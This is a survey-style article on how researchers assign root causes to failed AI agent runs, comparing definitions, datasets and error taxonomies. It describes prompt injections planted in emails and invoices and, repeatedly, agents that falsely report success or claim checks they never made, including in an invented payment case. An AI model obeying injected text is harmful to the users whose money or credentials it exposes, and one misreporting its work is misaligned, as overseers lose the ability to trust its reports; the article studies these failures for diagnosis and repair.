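# Assigning root cause to failures in long agent trajectories

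## What a failed agent run is and why its cause is sought

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by acting. It reads its instructions, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. When such a run fails, assigning a root cause means going back through its record and deciding which of the contributing errors or conditions should count as the cause. The answer is often a single step number or label, such as "planning error". Developers have mostly done this by hand. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) proposed automating it and presented that as a new research area.

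### The parts of a run

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits, and turns some of the model's text into actions. One such action is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the harness passes to another program, such as a search engine or a payment system. A fault can lie in either the model or the harness, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both together.

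The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run. It is divided into steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task, often with different roles. Under the turn-taking scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, exactly one agent acts at each step, so a mistake can be assigned to an agent as well as to a step. The size of a step varies between datasets. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses "step" for a whole engineering request with a budget of two to four hours. Interpreting a step number therefore requires knowing how the dataset defines a step.

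Some faults have names of their own. An injection is text planted in material the agent reads that acts on it as an instruction. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, give an everyday case: an agent has to change a user's password on the payment app Venmo, and an email dressed up as Venmo's asks it to reply with the new password. A hallucination is a statement by the agent that nothing in its record or sources supports, such as a call to a library function that does not exist. (Usage varies: *AgentHallu* (2026) applies the word to any trajectory whose answer diverges from the correct one.)

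A planning error is a choice of goals, order or checks that was inadequate given what the agent knew at the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. In one of its examples, an agent books a flight by checking each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews. Leaving baggage out of the plan would be a planning error, while misreading the allowance would be an execution error.

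### The grade and the diagnosis

A grader is the test or program that determines whether a run succeeded. Where possible, it checks the state of the world rather than the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether a reservation exists in the database.

Agents often claim success in runs that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. In a second benchmark, of personal-app tasks, it was 75.8% among failed runs in which the agent had explicitly declared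 success or failure. The models tested on that benchmark were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

A sound grade establishes whether the run failed, but not why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the analysis of a failure into three questions: whether the agent failed, why, and at what point the failure became inevitable. An ordinary program often throws an exception where it breaks, which helps the programmer start answering the second and third questions. An agent can continue past its error and finish normally with a wrong result.

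Lia and Dipta show that a grade alone can mislead people about why an agent failed. They took tasks from an existing benchmark, kept the instruction and the correct end state fixed, and added up to four everyday hazards to the environment, including an injection and a message from an acquaintance asking for something other than what the user wanted. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Someone who saw only the grades from the runs with hazards could easily have concluded that the tasks were too hard.

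Developers are the most obvious users of a diagnosis, and the causes useful to them are the ones they can change. Zhang and colleagues describe developers' routine as a cycle of running the system on a benchmark, tracing the failures to a component, changing that component, and running the system again. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends grading traces so that changes go to the part of the workflow that went wrong.

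People who train models also need to know where the error is. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward, and for long tasks the model usually receives only one, at the end, for the whole trajectory. Rahman and colleagues, who trained a small model to find the first mistake, argue that a reliable locator could make it possible to reward the correct steps and penalise the wrong one. If the locator picked the wrong step, training would presumably penalise a harmless one.

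Before looking for the step where an agent made an error, benchmark maintainers have to check whether it failed at all. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name would fail. OpenAI selected these problems because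 o3 struggled with them, so the figure does not estimate how common such flaws are in the benchmark as a whole.

Incident investigators get involved when a failure has done harm outside a test. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers incident reporting for models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page notes. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report on a serious incident includes a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led directly or indirectly to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An analysis that gave only a step number would be incomplete.

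### How a long failure unfolds

The error may come long before the visible failure, which makes diagnosis difficult for all of these users. Rahman and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence here on what happens between the two. They assembled 2,518 trajectories: 565 from software repair, 1,851 from computer use in a terminal and 102 from bioinformatics. The software runs averaged 28 steps and the terminal runs 33, and the longest reached 200. Every step in the software and terminal runs has a human-verified label of correct or incorrect. A step counts as an error if the agent committed to a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence it had at that point and that led away from any path to a solution.

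An error is much more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one. In software tasks, 3.0% of correct steps were followed by an error, compared with 40.4% of wrong steps. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Errors could bunch together because one produces the next, or because the task is hard or the model weak. Sinha and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly. They gave models a simple job, keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The effect was largely absent in models that reason before they answer. In present-day agents, then, a mistake may lead to later ones less because the model imitates it than because it leaves behind a problem such as a false belief or a broken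 file.

Zeng and colleagues find a similar pattern in models from late 2026, on a much coarser scale. Their agents carried one codebase through a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests. The agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a passed one and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because most of the tests recheck earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired defect makes the next request fail too.

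Even so, a mistake does not usually set off an unbroken string of further mistakes. If each step depended only on the one before it, the persistence rates of Rahman and colleagues would imply strings of about 1.7 wrong steps in software and 2.4 in terminal work before the steps look right again. Because the labels are local, a series of steps can look right while the agent is acting sensibly on a false belief.

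Hence 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs in the same work ended on a step that looked correct on its own. (A figure caption in the paper gives 83.5%, made up of 70.7% for software and 87.6% for terminal work.) Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the last step of an unsuccessful run is labeled "correct", and in about 43% of failed runs there was no single turning point to mark. Where annotators found no wrong step, the last step is automatically correct, so the count seems to mix earlier errors that no longer showed by the last step with failures that built up without any one clear error.

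How often an agent recovers from a mistake depends a good deal on the feedback it gets from its environment. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time and terminal agents 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test catches errors that the agent's reasoning missed. Advani's low figure for telecom, where a second party could check the result, is consistent with this explanation.

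The software and terminal runs came from 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models still often report success when they have failed. In a sample of final reports from the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tested, the agent declared the request complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of failures. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed requests, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%.

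### A misdirected payment

The following invented case combines these elements. A company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The company's vendor register lists the correct bank account of every supplier, and the agent has a tool for looking accounts up. The run takes 22 steps, most of them routine, but six of them matter.

| Step | What happens in the invented run |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent writes its plan and omits the check against the vendor register. |
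| 9 | It copies a bank account from hidden text in the invoice. |
| 10 | It writes that it has verified the account, though it has made no lookup. |
| 17 | It submits the payment, and the payment tool accepts the account unchecked. |
| 19 | The confirmation names an unknown payee, and the agent ignores this. |
| 22 | It reports that it has paid the invoice successfully. |

A grader that compared the receiving account with the register would fail this run, but someone who started reading at the end would find a tidy report of a completed payment, much like the reports in Advani's data of refunds that no database recorded.

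The diagnosis is harder, because nearly every row could be called the root cause. Step 3, a planning error, comes first, and if the plan had included the check, the agent would probably have noticed the wrong account. But the same plan would have done no harm with a genuine invoice. The false account enters at step 9 through an injection, and whoever planted the text does not appear in the trajectory. At step 10 the agent considers the right question but answers it with a hallucination, when one lookup would have exposed the fraud.

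Step 17 is a different sort of candidate because the weakness is in the payment tool. A tool that compared accounts with the register would have stopped the payment whatever the model had written. Step 19 resembles something Zeng and colleagues saw in real runs, where an agent's own type checker flagged 11 methods and the agent judged them acceptable. The money had already left by step 19, but someone who acted on the warning might still have recalled it. The report at step 22 moved no money, but it delayed any investigation.

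A developer could repair the plan, the handling of invoices, the unsupported claim or the tool, and would probably be right to repair more than one. But the usual form has room for only one entry, and researchers disagree on the rule for choosing which of the six steps to enter as the cause.

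## Choosing a definition of root cause

Most definitions of root cause are based on whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had got a particular step right. Deciding this means imagining, or actually running, a second version of the run with that step corrected. The definitions differ mainly on what happens after the corrected step, and on whether an error still counts if the agent could have fixed it later.

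### The earliest decisive error

Much later work adopts or adapts the definition of Zhang and colleagues, who also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed multi-agent runs on which many later methods are tested. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the recorded run, let Z equal 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step t. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

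$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

The formula leaves everything before step t unchanged, and the actions after it are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the agent's first mistake the root cause, however trivial, if the task is still solvable at that point. The run succeeds if that mistake is corrected and every later action is also correct, and no earlier step contains a mistake, so the first mistake is the minimum t that passes the test. For example, if an agent mistypes a search term at step 2, retypes it correctly at step 3 and misreads a table at step 30, the root cause is the typing error under this reading.

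One remedy is to keep the later actions as recorded and change only step t. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing errors through a run, asks a judge (a language model that assesses the run) whether correcting one step alone would make the final answer correct. The typing error no longer counts as a root cause, since the agent would still misread the table. But this definition fails when a run contains two independent fatal errors. If an agent planning a trip books the hotel for the wrong dates and also overspends the budget, correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, so neither error is decisive and the failure has no root cause. This is called overdetermination, in which each of two causes would have produced the failure alone.

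A third possibility is to correct step t and let the same agents continue. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) and *ReCast* (2026) both define the root this way, though *Who Broke the System?* does so only for runs that some single correction can fix. This definition is the closest to what a developer could observe, but an agent rarely behaves identically twice, so the outcome depends partly on chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as causal if at least one of several replacement actions leads to success. Suppose an agent would succeed in one rerun out of ten whatever it did at that step. Five attempts would then produce at least one success about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a step that made no difference would count as a cause. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs do succeed by chance. Comparing the measured chances of success with and without the correction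 would address this problem but would require many more reruns.

A run can contain several decisive errors, and methods differ in which one they treat as the root cause. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. According to *Repairs for Whom?*, a method called Causal Agent Replay looks for the latest significant step. *DeFA* (2026) has a judge compare how directly each candidate explains the failure.

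Zhang and colleagues did not strictly follow their own formula either. They told their human annotators to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious if several agents had made mistakes. They asked one judge for the step where the agent at fault first went wrong, and another for the most critical mistake. A judge that correctly finds the first mistake can therefore disagree with a label that marks the most serious one.

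*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used Claude, a language model, to find the step where the error entered in 88 of the same runs. In 37 of them, that step came before the one the human label marks as decisive. Some of these 37 may be Claude's mistakes, but we would expect the human labels to fall later if the annotators gave more weight to how serious an error was than to how early it came.

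### Errors that nobody repaired

Two other datasets deal with the harmless typing error by excluding mistakes that the agent later put right. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, define the root as

$$r^* = \min\{\,t : \text{step } t \text{ introduces a decisive error that no later step repairs}\,\}$$

Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error are not root causes. In one case, at step 73, a travel-planning agent misreads nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later correction to the food and activity budget does not change the lodging figure, so step 73 remains the root cause.

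Multi-agent systems need a further rule, because one agent often acts on another's instructions. The root is the instruction if it contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out faithfully, but it is the recipient's step if the recipient departs from a sound instruction. In a software-repair run, the message at step 27 was a request for a new parser that didn't mention connecting it to the function that needed its output. The annotators marked step 27 as the root, not the coding that followed.

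In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first critical failure from which the agent does not recover. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then worked backward from the end to find this one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues look for much the same failure but search in the opposite direction.

Barke and colleagues define root cause differently from Who&When. When they relabelled 44 runs from that dataset, only 16 received the same step as before. In one run, the original label is step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not access some documents. The coordinating agent later gave the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a paper and then, at step 33, tried to open it under a path that did not exist. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 because the system had worked around the earlier problem. Some of the 28 differences probably come from people reading the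 same log differently rather than from the change in definition.

Barke and colleagues call such a failure "unrecoverable", though their procedure shows only that the agent did not recover, not that it could not have.

### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make that question their definition. Write τ≤t for the record up to and including step t. The root is then the earliest step after which every feasible continuation c fails:

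$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus c)=1 \text{ for every feasible } c\,\}$$

Under this formula, a single lucky continuation is enough to move the root later. An agent that has built on a false assumption for 40 steps might still discard its work at step 41 and start again. If it has the budget to do so and has done nothing irreversible, the root falls later, often at the very end. The result depends on whether "feasible" covers anything the harness permits or only what this agent might plausibly do. The annotators of this dataset of 220 failed runs seem to have read it narrowly. In two of the three systems, most of the marked steps are near the beginning, where an agent could in principle still have changed course.

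Many agents restart a task within a single run. *DoVer* (2025) describes a Who&When run that contains four attempts at the task, and calls the choice of one root-cause step for the whole session inherently ambiguous. A definition that assumes all later actions are correct places the root cause in the first attempt that contains a mistake, while one that requires every continuation to fail places it in the last attempt.

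Chen and colleagues add a principle about roles that is not in the formula. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues label the checker's step as the root cause, because until then the system could still have recovered. Zhang, Feng and colleagues label the first agent's step, because under their rule a verifier's failure to catch an error never replaces the step that introduced it. The two datasets would therefore disagree on what is probably a common kind of failure, and a method developed on one will look worse than it is on the other.

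*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single definition by recording three steps for each run: the decisive error, lock-in, after which no recovery was observed, and the first observable sign that something was wrong. It covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working in a terminal, using seven models from 2025. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

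Agents typically have fewer steps to correct themselves than the five-step difference between these medians suggests. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between error and lock-in for each run and found a median of one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, but in 239 runs, about a fifth, it was longer than ten steps.

In one of their cases, an agent's command to enter a code repository failed at step 2 without any message. The agent assumed it had worked, and by step 6 it was setting up a website in the wrong directory. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program returned an error because the directory was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, although the agent could presumably still have copied its finished pages into the repository at step 23. They acknowledge that their lock-in is empirical. It marks where this agent stopped doing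 anything that might have corrected the error, which can be long before recovery becomes impossible.

### The payment example under each rule

Applied to the invented payment run, the rules lead to five of its six important steps.

| Rule | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, all later actions correct | 3 | Omitting the register check is the first mistake, and a faultless run from there pays the right account. |
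| Earliest decisive error, later actions as recorded | 9 | A better plan alone would not stop the agent copying the false account. With the right account at step 9, the same later steps pay the supplier. |
| Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | 9 | The false account enters here and nobody corrects it. The missed check at step 10 does not replace it. |
| First critical failure without recovery | 9 | The agent never gets past it. If company rules required a check in the plan, step 3 would be the better answer. |
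| Every feasible continuation fails | 17 | Until the agent submits the payment, one lookup could still save the run. |
| Three timestamps | 9, 10, 19 | The error enters at 9, the agent stops questioning the account at 10, and the unknown payee appears at 19. |

Facts outside the run can change which step is the root cause. If the bank could still recall the transfer, step 17 would no longer be the point of no return, and the root cause would move to step 19, where the agent ignored the warning, or to a later step. If a separate checking agent had written the false verification at step 10, the root cause would be step 10 under the principle about roles.

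None of the rules assigns the root cause to the person who hid the text in the invoice, or to the payment tool that checked nothing against the register. Most definitions only count an agent's actions. The formula of Zhang and colleagues considers only pairs of an agent and a step. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which diagnoses search agents, forbids its judge to name a tool's output as the root cause. If the decisive evidence is in that output, the judge has to choose the agent's message that made the call, or a later one that accepted, ignored or misused the result.

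This restriction can hide real causes, because a label made of an agent and a step cannot describe a failure that starts outside the agents. Wang and colleagues scanned the Who&When runs of one hand-built system and found that 26 of 58 had ended when a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Omissions and hindsight

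The error at step 3 of the payment run is an omission, and omissions are hard to assign to a single step. The agent did not look up the account at step 3 or at any of steps 4 to 16, so the definition needs a rule for which of these missed chances counts as the root cause.

One way to settle it is to compare the failed run with successful ones. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the first action that contradicts the strategy of a successful reference run. If the agent is stuck in a loop, it marks the step where the agent entered the loop. If the agent looked up the account at step 5 in the reference runs for the payment task, the omission would be assigned to step 5. But a different route may be just as good, so an early, harmless difference can be mistaken for the error. *SearchAuditor* gives priority to the message in which the agent makes a bad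 commitment explicit, such as accepting a source without verifying it. In the payment run, that would be step 9 or 10.

Whether an omission was a mistake depends on what the agent knew at the time. The paying agent had the register available from the start, so its plan was probably inadequate even given what it knew then. If the lookup tool had become available only at step 12, the plan could be faulted only in hindsight.

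In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that a step contributes to a failure if it is erroneous given the task and the record up to that point, the error contributes to the outcome, and nobody corrects it later. Hallucinations, wrong tool calls and failures to deal with a tool's error all qualify. The definition does not require that correcting the step alone would save the run. They argue that several errors often combine, and that annotators can neither obtain an ideal replacement action nor regenerate the rest of the run. The definition can therefore identify more than one step per failure. It still relies partly on hindsight, since only the finished run shows whether anyone corrected the error.

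The other definitions rely more on hindsight. Zhang, Feng and colleagues note that a root cause need not be recognisable when it occurs. If an agent follows a sensible reading of an ambiguous request and that reading turns out to be wrong, the counterfactual test still counts the step as decisive. Wang and colleagues keep a separate category, "specification", for runs in which the brief was defective and the agent could not have known.

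### Matching the definition to its use

For repair, it is usually best to start with the earliest unrepaired error, correct it, and let the same agent continue from there to confirm that the outcome changes. *DeFA* sensibly adds the condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that point. Even with a well-chosen step, the developer still has to work out what to change. Wang and colleagues estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

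For training, actions should be judged by what the model knew at the time. Training should not penalise a reasonable action that happened to end badly, or a first mistake that did no harm. Nor should it rely on the point of no return, which can leave the original error unpenalised and punish only the last missed chance to recover. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, defines the diagnosis relative to the instructions the model had when it failed. When the system cannot isolate one cause, it labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. Without these labels, training could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

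For an operator who wants to stop doomed runs early, lock-in matters more than the decisive error. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so stopping at the first error would have ended most of the runs that went on to succeed.

But lock-in is hard to recognise during a run. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor, showing it the opening portions of 600 runs, half of them successful, and asking whether lock-in had already happened. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Such a monitor could reduce the cost of runs that were already lost, but it would prevent few failures.

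Identifying a single step is least useful for accountability. Responsibility depends on who had which duty and what they could have known, and a formula about outcomes includes neither. Chen and colleagues' attention to roles helps, since an agent whose only job is checking has plainly failed when it lets an invented fact through. But a label that names only the checker leaves out the agent that invented the fact. Zhang, Feng and colleagues record the responsible role separately from the step, so the agent at fault need not be the one that wrote the marked entry. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and accepts several attributions of one failure as valid, each with its own rationale. Someone investigating the misdirected payment would also have to consider the company's choice of payment tool, which was not a step in the trajectory.

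## Sorting faults by component and by kind of error

An investigator has to record which component was at fault and, separately, what kind of error occurred there, in order to cover faults outside the agent, such as the payment tool's missing check. Developers often use one word for both. "Hallucination", for example, can mean that the model invented a fact or that the harness dropped the document containing the correct one.

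### Which component was at fault

An agent system has at least four components that can fail: the model, the harness, the grader and the environment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as websites, files and, in tests, simulated people. Raj, Lee and colleagues separate these components in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) because they need different repairs. A faulty model needs further training, a faulty harness needs a redesign, and a faulty environment or grader needs a corrected benchmark.

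They use a taxonomy that Raj and other colleagues had published earlier in 2026 in *Model or Harness?*. It is "interaction-centric", meaning it places a failure between two components. Each label names the edge (the pair of components that were interacting), the fault side (the component responsible) and the failure mode (what went wrong). Possible fault sides include the model, the task's owner, the environment, a tool, the grader and a third party. If an agent stops too early, the edge is owner–model, the fault side is the model and the mode is "satisficing", or settling for a result that looks good enough.

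In one test case, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, moved the fault from the model to the environment after seeing more evidence. A user had asked an agent to clear Saturday's appointments, schedule an event, invite a friend and reschedule if the friend proposed another time. The agent waited once for a reply, received none and stopped. The judge at first read only the trajectory. The wait had taken about three seconds of real time, so the judge labeled the failure as satisficing by the model. It then opened the configuration file and the console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and the environment had produced nothing. The judge changed its label to "stale state delivery".

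Often the agent also handles another component's fault badly. The judge's instructions still class a broken environment, wrong grader, bad tool or dropped instruction as a non-model fault, even if the agent's recovery was clumsy. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) also allows a mixed label, alongside agentic and non-agentic. For example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent invented a wrong argument, and non-agentic if the request was valid but the outside service was down. It may be mixed if the service returned malformed data and the agent neglected to check them.

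Under Raj and colleagues' rule, the malformed data would probably count as the tool's fault alone. The rule stops investigators from blaming an agent for everything it failed to catch, but it also hides a possible repair, which is to add a check on the agent's side.

An investigator using Raj and colleagues' taxonomy can assign the fault in the invented payment run to a third party, whoever wrote the hidden text. But the judge's instructions also tie every label to the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done. That point is step 3, where the model left the register check out of its plan. This rule would assign the fault to the model, so the investigator still has to decide whether it takes priority over the third-party label.

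### Faults to exclude before blaming the agent

If no agent could have passed a task, a search for the agent's decisive error has no correct answer, but a judge will usually name an error anyway. The judge prompt published with Who&When even requires the judge to "decide one single agent in your mind" if no agent made an obvious mistake. It therefore makes sense to check the task, the grader and the infrastructure before reading the trajectory for mistakes.

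A task is impossible if it requires a tool or information that the agent lacked. The most direct check is for a person to attempt the task with the same tools. Barke and colleagues categorize such cases as "intent not supported", a label they gave to 2 of 29 failed runs in retail customer service and 3 of 44 in web and file tasks.

One can check a grader by giving it a result known to be correct and seeing whether the grader accepts it. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" would have failed this check. Comparing the grader's criteria with the agent's instruction can also reveal faults, because a grader can work as written and still test for something the instruction didn't include. Raj and colleagues call this an instruction-grader mismatch.

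Infrastructure faults include timeouts, refused connections and content filters like the one that stopped some of the Who&When runs. The evidence for them may be in system logs outside the trajectory.

Separating model faults from harness faults is harder. One useful test, described in *Aegis* (2025), is to give the model the failed operation again without the rest of the run. When agents had mishandled a tool's output, the model could consistently perform the same operation correctly in isolation. It could also consistently apply rules it had broken during the run, such as which flights a customer may change. *Aegis* concludes that the surrounding context had distracted the model.

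The test suggests that the developer could solve the problem by changing what the harness includes in the model's context. The model may still be partly at fault, since coping with a long context is part of an agent's job. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and o3. Newer models may be harder to distract, but the test works with any model.

The harness can also omit essential information from the model's input. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists such missing information, which it calls "insufficient context", as a reasoning failure. The faulty reasoning does occur in the model, but if the harness left the information out, training the model to reason better would probably not help much.

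Judges tend to miss faults outside the agent. Raj and colleagues had Opus 4.8 label 50 failed runs, some of which had failed because of a defect in the benchmark. The judge identified 5% of the defects after one reading and 50% when told to reread the run and derive its label afresh. It raised no false alarms either time. A program built to audit benchmarks found 83%, but only 51% of the runs it flagged were defective. Deleting every flagged run would therefore remove almost as many sound runs as defective ones.

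### How deleting runs changes the counts

Many researchers delete runs that failed for reasons outside the agent. Yeh and colleagues collected 100 failed runs and removed 12 because a search service had timed out on every query or the log was empty. This was reasonable because they wanted to test methods of finding an agent's errors, and a timeout is too easy to find to be informative. But the 88 remaining failures are all the agent's by construction, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often agents are at fault. Barke and colleagues likewise chose their 42 incident-response runs from those with at least one agent failure.

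Deleting the 12 runs also inflates each remaining agent error's share of the failures. If an error caused 44 of the original 100 failures, its share would rise from 44% to 50%.

The distortion grows as more runs are deleted. Li and colleagues extracted 1,196 failures from public reports and code changes on GitHub, and classified 51.7% as agentic, 47.5% as non-agentic and 0.8% as mixed. Tool misuse by the agent accounted for 14.9% of all failures, but would have accounted for 28.8% if they had kept only the agentic ones.

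These shares do not estimate how often deployed agents fail for each reason, because developers can easily report a broken interface but may never notice a poor plan. Li and colleagues also collected 397 failures described in research papers. Failures of external tools and interfaces made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in papers. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from reporting habits. One such habit could be deleting infrastructure failures from research datasets.

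Some evidence suggests that component labels point to the right repair. Li and colleagues examined 50 GitHub failures in which an agent was carrying out an action, and found a visible fix for 17. Of these, developers had repaired all ten failures labelled non-agentic outside the agent, and four of the seven labelled agentic inside it. The sample is small, and the reports that annotators worked from sometimes included the fix, so the labels may partly reflect where the repair was made.

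Dataset builders can avoid the bias by keeping the excluded runs in a separate group and publishing their number and the reasons for excluding them. It also helps to include faults outside the agent in the list of causes. In the web and file tasks of Barke and colleagues, 13 of 44 critical failures fell under a single label that covers blocked pages, policy refusals, missing tools and unreachable services. However, none of their nine categories covers a faulty grader, so an annotator would have to label that fault inconclusive or attribute it to the agent.

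### Lists of error kinds

The best-known list of error kinds is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. System design issues include repeating a step or losing the conversation history. Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information from another agent or ignoring what it said. Task verification covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all. Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out hallucination.

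They developed the list through grounded theory, a method from the social sciences. Annotators read the records without preset categories, name each problem they see, and merge similar names into categories until further records add no new categories. Barke and colleagues used the same method for the nine categories of their AGENTRX benchmark. *AgentDebug* instead bases its categories on the design of an agent and sorts errors by module: memory, reflection, planning, action and system.

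| List | What it classifies | Do the labels exclude each other? | How the list was derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, by Cemri and colleagues | Mostly symptoms, such as a repeated step, with some mechanisms, such as withheld information | No. One run can have several modes. | Grounded theory, from close analysis of 150 multi-agent runs |
| AGENTRX, by Barke and colleagues | Mostly mechanisms, such as invented information, with some places, such as a system failure | Only by rule. Each run gets one critical label, but some definitions overlap. | Grounded theory, from 115 failed runs in three domains |
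| *AgentDebug* | First the place (the module), then the mechanism within it | Only by rule. A run can contain errors in several modules, and the method picks one as the root. | From the modules of an agent's design, then used to annotate runs from three benchmarks |

A single event can fit two labels when one list mixes symptoms (what someone reading the record sees), mechanisms (how the error came about) and places (the component or module where it happened). Suppose an agent runs the same search five times because the harness keeps removing the results from its context. In MAST, this is both "step repetition" and "loss of conversation history". Both labels are correct, because the first describes the symptom and the second the mechanism. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, the same event is both a "step loop", which is a control-flow failure, and "insufficient context", which is a reasoning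 failure. An annotator who must choose one label will probably pick the more visible one, and the harness fault will then be counted as looping by the agent.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can look the same in the record. If an agent seems to lack a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the first agent may have received it and ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the history.

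The overlap also affects injection and hallucination. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for groups of agents, maps several faults onto the MAST modes. Injection and hallucination can each appear as "task derailment" or "conversation reset", so a developer cannot tell from either label alone whether to filter the agent's inputs or check its claims.

Some lists put one contested label under another. *TRAIL* (2025), a taxonomy and benchmark for agent errors, classifies as a decision-making error a model's failure to distinguish its own instructions from instructions in data. An injection would then count as poor judgement by the agent, and the label wouldn't show that someone had planted the text. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats some plans based on faulty logic as hallucinations, so the same error can be labelled a planning error in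 one dataset and a hallucination in another.

Error categories can overlap even when each run gets only one label. Barke and colleagues define "invention of new information" to include omitting relevant information without justification. Their category for misinterpreting a tool's output covers cases where the agent considered only part of that output. If an agent reads a list of ten products and reports nine, either label fits.

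A matching label does not establish a cause either, because an agent can make the same error and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. The failure mode that best separated the two was "incorrect verification", where an agent approves a wrong result. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones with GPT-OSS-120B.

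The lists classify different things, so their counts are hard to combine. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to separate parties and do not share their private information. Its failure modes map only approximately onto MAST's, and several of them often correspond to a single MAST mode. Some MAST modes, such as loss of conversation history, have no counterpart in its list because they apply only when the agents share one process. Li and colleagues found that 63% of their GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, many of them failures of tools and outside services. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together.

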